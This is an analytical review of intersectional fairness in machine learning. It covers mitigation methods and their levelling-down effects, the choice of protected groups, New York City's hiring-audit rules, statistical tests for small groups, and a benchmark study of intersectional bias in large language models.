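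In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) looked for leveling down in four popular methods. Adversarial training tries to stop a second network from predicting people's attributes from the model's internal representation, and INLP removes the parts of the representation that reveal them. FairGrad changes the groups' weights during training, and Fair MixUp trains on blends of examples from different groups. One task was to detect smiles in face photographs from CelebA, with groups defined by sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. Another was to detect anxiety from written answers, with groups defined by gender, race, age and income. The table shows false positive rates for the best-off and worst-off groups, and the differential fairness score ε (lower is fairer).

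| Method | Smiles: best-off | Smiles: worst-off | Smiles: ε | Anxiety: best-off | Anxiety: worst-off | Anxiety: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8% | 36% | 0.36 | 27% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Adversarial | 7% | 32% | 0.31 | 28% | 53% | 0.43 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 | 33% | 59% | 0.49 |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 0.32 | 27% | 49% | 0.36 |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 0.38 | 30% | 61% | 0.58 |

FairGrad clearly levelled down on smiles. Its ε improved, but both the best-off and the worst-off groups had more false positives. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that levelling down is common, but they count any method that leaves either group worse off than the baseline does. That includes INLP on smiles, where the worst-off group gained two points and the best-off lost one. In the anxiety task, three methods harmed the worst-off group, but ε also got worse, so the measure reflected the harm.

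Their broader finding, that the methods offer no consistent improvement over the baseline, is better supported. The methods' advantage shrank as the experimenters added attributes. In CelebA, the best method beat the baseline on the worst-off group's result by 0.26 with one attribute but by 0.03 with four, when only adversarial training was ahead. The worst-off group's results also got worse under every method, including the baseline, which they attribute to having fewer training examples per group. The experimenters let the baseline, like every other method, resample the training data to balance groups and classes, so the comparison shows that the specialised methods add little to resampling, which is itself a simple form of mitigation.

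Maheshwari and colleagues also propose a new measure that averages the worst-off group's error rate with the best-off group's error rate divided by the worst-off group's. A lower score is meant to indicate a fairer model, but the second number reaches its maximum of 1 when the groups have equal error rates. With equal weights, a model with 5% errors in both groups scores 0.525. One with 10% errors in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.325 and appears fairer, so the groups' own error rates are a safer guide.

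*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh et al., 2024), a later comparison whose co-authors include Gohar and Cheng, suggests that rankings of mitigation methods are unreliable. It tested seven methods on seven datasets while varying training settings such as the learning rate and network size. An earlier benchmark had used one group of settings and ranked a method called HSIC best. Under other settings, different methods matched or beat HSIC, and after tuning, several were competitive on almost every dataset. The tests used only one protected attribute per dataset, race or age, so they don't show how the methods treat intersectional groups.

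Ganesh and colleagues also found that with mitigation methods, more people received predictions that depended partly on arbitrary choices in training, an effect that average accuracy does not show. They trained sets of similarly accurate models on census data and measured the share of people whose predictions depended on which model was used. It was 17% with ordinary training and between 28% and 47% with the mitigation methods.

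### Newer methods for many small groups

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, show how thinly 18 attributes divide the communities data. Each attribute has two values, so there are 262,144 possible combinations of all 18. Only 1,180 of these contain any communities, and only five contain more than 1% of the data.

The DRAF method tries to protect only the intersectional groups above a minimum size and the broader groups defined by one or two attributes. The broader groups matter because a gap can look small when it is split among smaller groups. In the paper's example, four groups of ten people have approval rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Each group has a weighted gap of 0.1, but the first two share a value of one attribute and have a combined weighted gap of 0.2.

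During training, a single adversary searches for the weighted mix of group memberships most closely related to the model's predictions, and the model is trained to weaken that relationship. Using one adversary for all groups limits the computation needed. In a timing test, going from 16 to 16,384 groups increased the running time by only 27%.

On census data, Kim and colleagues compared a version of DRAF with FairICP, another 2025 method. Both aim to equalise true and false positive rates:

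| Method | Accuracy | Average of the largest weighted gaps in the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 0.0422 |
| FairICP | 80.4% | 0.0091 |
| DRAF | 80.4% | 0.0030 |

DRAF reduced the gap by 93% but lowered accuracy by five points. These figures don't rule out levelling down, since they give the gaps between groups but not each group's own rates. The score also weights groups by size, so the smallest groups barely affect it. Kim and colleagues examined groups by size and found that DRAF reliably helped large ones, but results for small ones varied widely and were often no better than with ordinary training.

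Němeček and colleagues (2026) replace the Auditor's approximate search with mixed-integer optimisation, which can find the best solution to a problem with yes-or-no choices and prove that no better one exists. Their program trains a classifier, finds the group with the largest violation, adds a fairness limit for that group and trains again. It often needs fewer than ten limits. It produces a single classifier simple enough for people to inspect, rather than a random draw from thousands of classifiers. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially.

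They also prove that the group with the largest weighted gap is the one whose share of approved applicants differs most from its share of rejected applicants. Black women are 1.8% of the lender's approved applicants and 7.3% of its rejected ones. This difference of 5.5 percentage points equals their weighted gap divided by the product of the overall approval and rejection rates, or 0.0136/0.25. An auditor can therefore report the result as two easily understood percentages.

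Gohar and Cheng hoped for general-purpose methods that developers could add to any model. DRAF and mixed-integer optimisation can both work with more than one fairness measure but require training a new model. A 2024 method by François Hu and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues used for comparison, is closer to this goal. It adjusts the scores of a trained model, one attribute at a time, until every group has the same distribution of scores. It works with many kinds of model, but it still requires each person's protected attributes and is designed only to achieve statistical parity.

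## The survey's open problems and its use in evaluating harms from AI

Gohar and Cheng end their survey with seven open problems:

1. Datasets contain too few people from marginalised groups, and methods that work without demographic data can't guarantee help for groups missing from the data.
2. Most definitions protect only groups that suit the statistics or the computation, which leaves open who should choose the groups.
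3. Most mitigation methods serve one particular definition of fairness, and developers lack a general tool that they could add to any model.
4. Equal rates can leave a group badly under-represented, so fairness may require more than parity.
5. Auditors need better ways to generate test cases that expose unfair treatment of particular combinations.
6. Researchers need to understand how intersectional bias spreads through development, from data collection to the finished algorithm.
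7. There is little evidence of how well the definitions work on real data, especially for the groups they fail to protect.

Methods such as DRAF have made some progress towards general-purpose mitigation. Other work has further examined how to choose the groups, how to evaluate groups with little data, and whether parity is enough.

### Which groups should count?

Gohar and Cheng draw on the philosopher Youjin Kong for the problem of choosing groups. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that definitions based on parity face a dilemma:

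1. On the usual view, a model is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the approval rate, is about the same for every combination of protected attributes.
2. The list of attributes that might need protection has no natural end.
3. A developer must therefore either require parity for every possible combination or stop somewhere.
4. Requiring it for every combination splits people into smaller and smaller groups until each person stands alone. Parity between individuals does nothing specific about discrimination against women of colour.
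5. Stopping somewhere leaves some groups out, and critics can call any rule for choosing them arbitrary.
6. Parity therefore either loses sight of groups altogether or repeats the gerrymandering that it was supposed to prevent.

To support the second premise, Kong imagines an employer where Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees have done well, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have not. A hiring model trained on this history would rank the visa holders higher. No one could tell from the data whether the citizens need protection or the pattern is a coincidence.

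The case against requiring parity for every intersectional group is convincing. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion combinations, so even a dataset of everyone alive would average about eight people per group.

The case against stopping is weaker, because a rule that critics can call arbitrary may still have good reasons behind it. An employer who tests for race and gender can point to a long record of discrimination, and there is no such record for the location of a university. Kong replies that legal lists of protected attributes leave out groups the law has not yet recognised, as they did with sexual orientation until recently. This shows that any list should stay open to revision, but some lists are still better than others. A test of race and gender together catches the lender that approves 20% of Black women, even if nobody has tested for disability.

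Kong gives the more difficult example of airport body scanners. The operator selects "male" or "female", and the machine compares the passenger's body with a norm for that sex. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary writer, described setting off the alarm whichever button the operator pressed. An auditor can't compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system has no such category.

Gohar and Cheng suggest involving diverse stakeholders in choosing the groups. This would have helped with the scanner, since a nonbinary traveller could have pointed out the missing category. It also gives a developer a better reason for stopping than statistical convenience, and makes the choice of groups easier to challenge. But someone still has to make that choice and decide whom to consult, and a group that is missing from the data may also be left out of the consultation. Stakeholders will also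 disagree. For a tool that predicts reoffending, Kong would consult prisoners, police, judges and social workers, among others, and Gohar and Cheng don't explain how to settle a dispute between them.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City had to make this choice in law. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

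DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for "intersectional categories" that combine them. The categories come from a federal reporting form and do not include age or disability. The rule's examples use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, giving 14 combinations. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate to get an "impact ratio". This is the max-min calculation from the survey, reported for every group. The employer must publish the results, but the rule sets no minimum ratio.

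An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must justify the omission and still give the category's size and selection rate. The rule gives two worked examples of this, and in the second, the rate is the share of applicants who scored above the median.

| Category | Applicants | Share of data | Selected or above median | Impact ratio | May the auditor omit it? |
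|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native women (example 1) | 17 of 2,571 | 0.7% | 7 | 0.789 | Yes |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (example 2) | 4 of 168 | 2.4% | 3 | 1.00 | No |
| Asian women (example 2) | 12 of 168 | 7.1% | 3 | 0.33 | No |

In the first example, Native American women have the lowest ratio and the only one below four-fifths. If the auditor omits them, the lowest published ratio is 0.806. The auditor has a statistical reason to omit them, since one more successful applicant would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Omitting the ratio also hides little, because anyone can calculate it from the published rates.

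The bigger flaw is that the limit depends on a group's share of the data, while the reliability of a rate depends mainly on the number of people in the group. In the second example, the auditor must report a ratio for a group of four men. That group also ties for the highest rate, so it helps set the standard for everyone else. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the same rule would let the auditor omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure accurately.

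The ratios exclude people whose sex or race is unknown. In the first example, that is 250 people, or 9% of everyone the tool assessed, and the auditor has to report only how many there were.

### Is the gap more than chance?

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, offer an alternative to a fixed cutoff. They compare a group's approval rate with everyone else's and test whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. The auditor counts approvals and refusals inside the group and outside it, then chooses a method:

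- If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor divides the gap by its standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a violation at the usual 5% level.
- If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every approval rate as equally likely, updates this on the data and draws many plausible values of the gap. If the middle 95% of them excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

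The lender with 1,100 applicants approved only 10 Black women, so the Bayesian method applies. The middle 95% of gaps runs from about 41 to 18 percentage points below everyone else, which is a clear violation. For the 17 Native American women in New York's example, it runs from 26 points below to 17 points above, so the test finds no violation. It also finds none for the 12 Asian women, though only narrowly. Finding no violation doesn't show that either tool is fair. The data on Native American women are compatible with a large disadvantage, which the range shows and a single ratio does not.

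Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least nine are refused. If the model refuses 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, and in a group of 35 it does so only when everyone is refused. Many hiring tools reject most applicants, so their auditors will often be unable to detect discrimination against small groups.

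In experiments on records of US criminal defendants and on census data, the researchers compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points. For one small group of defendants, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while the test consistently found too little evidence of a violation. For a large census group, the test detected a small gap that was within the limit. The researchers also found that no single limit on subgroup fairness's weighted gap could reproduce the test's results, though that comparison assumes the test is right.

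The test is unreliable for the very smallest groups. The lender rejected all five applicants in its fifth group, and the middle 95% of gaps for that group runs from about 50 to 4 points below everyone else, so the test reports a violation based on five rejections. In the earlier example of 1,024 groups of five, coin tosses would reject everyone in about 32 groups and approve everyone in about 32 others. The test would raise about 64 false alarms, because it is applied to each group separately without adjusting for the number of groups. In very large groups, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, so an auditor still has to judge whether a gap matters.

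### When equal rates are not enough

Gohar and Cheng note that equal hiring rates can't fix the under-representation of Black women in technology. If an employer hires the same fraction of applicants from every group, each group's share of new hires equals its share of applicants, so a group that rarely applies will remain under-represented.

Kong gives the example of a philosophy graduate programme with 30 white male applicants and 3 Black female ones. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, so Black women are 9% of both applicants and new students. Kong argues that it may be fairer to admit two or all three of the Black women alongside the ten white men, which would raise Black women's share of new students to 17% or 23%.

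This remedy conflicts with the definitions in the survey that require equal rates. A programme that admitted two-thirds of Black women and one-third of white men would give white men an impact ratio of 0.5. The remedy is also limited because only three Black women applied. Kong attributes the low number of applicants to a shortage of Black women professors who could act as mentors, departments that don't take subjects such as Black feminist thought seriously, and a culture that discourages undergraduates from applying. A metric calculated from applications can't measure these causes.

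In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) turn such concerns into ten recommendations. They build on Ben Green's 2022 distinction between formal and substantive fairness. Formal fairness means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also requires considering the social conditions behind people's records and the effects of the decision on their lives. For example, being refused a loan may be an inconvenience for one applicant and a disaster for another, even if their groups have identical refusal rates.

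The recommendations include questioning whether the decision process is neutral, mapping who holds power, and considering privilege as well as disadvantage. In hiring, for example, a Black woman may have become skilled at resolving conflict from years of dealing with racism. She may not think to list this on a CV, and an employer may not value it if she does, so a model trained on past CVs will probably not account for it. Mirsch and colleagues add that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy a system. None of the survey's six definitions could lead to that conclusion, because a model can satisfy them and still serve a harmful purpose.

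The proposal's weakness is that nobody can test whether a system meets it. Mirsch and colleagues deliberately avoid fixed rules, so two auditors could apply all ten recommendations to the same hiring tool and reach opposite conclusions. The recommendations also can't replace measurement, because without calculating approval rates, nobody would know that the lender approves only 20% of Black women.

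### Testing language models

The survey covers little about generative AI. Its review of language research covers numerical representations of words, programs that detect sentiment, and early language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Several studies it cites found more bias against groups such as Black women than against women or Black people in general. It also describes a tool that repeats the mistake of considering race and gender separately. The tool links a word to Black women only if it also links the word to women and to Black people, so it can miss "hair weaves", a phrase associated with Black women in particular.

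The survey's definitions work best for decisions such as loan approvals, where each person belongs to known groups and the outcome is clearly good or bad. A chatbot's reply may not concern any particular person, and readers may disagree about whether it is favourable.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) take a much broader view of harm in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a guide that Gohar co-authored. They list seven things to evaluate in a system before it has a specific use: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. Five more categories cover effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. The survey's definitions are directly relevant to bias and unequal performance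 but don't help with most of the rest. Solaiman and colleagues observe that many bias evaluations use "distinct or binary groups" because intersectionality is hard to put into practice. They cite the survey in a footnote for further reading but don't recommend any of its six definitions.

In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb applied two of those definitions to six models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and three from Google (Gemma 3 and the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5). They used multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a public benchmark, with 2,880 on race and socioeconomic status and 5,232 on race and gender. In one question, security staff at a store speak to a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist, and the model must say who was not involved in theft. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is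 "unknown", while the rest add details that determine the answer.

To apply the definitions, the researchers counted an answer as favourable if it went against the stereotype. They then calculated subgroup fairness, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data, and differential fairness, which uses the ratio between groups' rates. The best score on both measures is 0.

| Questions | Subgroup fairness, range | Models with unbounded differential fairness | Differential fairness of the others |
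|---|---|---|---|
| Race and status, ambiguous | 0.01–0.02 | 5 of 6 | 1.09 |
| Race and status, clear | 0.02–0.03 | 0 of 6 | 0.36–1.11 |
| Race and gender, ambiguous | 0.00–0.01 | 3 of 6 | 0.00–0.53 |
| Race and gender, clear | 0.00–0.02 | 5 of 6 | 2.37 |

For the same answers, subgroup fairness never exceeded 0.03, which looks nearly perfect, while differential fairness was unbounded in 13 of the 24 cases.

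The benchmark combines 15 labels for race and ethnicity with two genders, making 30 groups. With so many groups, a low subgroup fairness score is almost inevitable. If the groups were equally common, even a gap of 100 percentage points for one of them would score only 1/30, or 0.033.

Differential fairness has the opposite problem. It becomes infinite whenever one group receives no favourable answers and another receives at least one. If a model gives no favourable answers to 100 questions about one group and two to 100 questions about another, its score is infinite. One favourable answer about the first group would lower the score to 0.69. Groups with no favourable answers are likely in the ambiguous half, where good models nearly always answer "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" to 99% of the 2,616 ambiguous race–gender questions would give only about 26 other answers, fewer than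 one per group. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no other answers and scored a perfect 0, but a single favourable answer could have made its score infinite.

The clear questions on race and status are the most informative because every score is finite. Gemini 2.0 Flash's differential fairness score of 1.11 means that the model was about three times as likely to give some outcome for one group as for another. Its subgroup fairness score of 0.02 does not reflect this disparity. Llama 3 had the best differential fairness score, 0.36, but also the lowest accuracy, 67%, so fairness scores should be read alongside error rates.

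The race–gender results need more caution. Five models answered 84% to 93% of the clear questions correctly, yet the study reports a separate bias score close to the maximum for these models on the same questions. Both can be true only if most of the correct answers counted as biased, which suggests the question set is unbalanced. The imbalance may also have affected the two fairness scores.

Boufaied and colleagues also asked each model 448 of the questions 20 times. Llama 3 gave at least one stereotyped answer to each of the 112 ambiguous questions with negative wording, such as those asking who had stolen something, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave none. Asking each question only once would miss some of these answers.

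Newer models have since appeared, so the scores are not a guide to current systems. The disagreement between the two definitions comes from their formulas and will recur with any model that rarely gives a favourable answer. Auditors of language models, unlike auditors of lenders, can write more questions about a small group, but they may need a great many. If a model answers "unknown" 99% of the time, an auditor would need at least 3,000 ambiguous questions about a group to collect the 30 favourable answers that Ferrara and colleagues require for their large-sample test.
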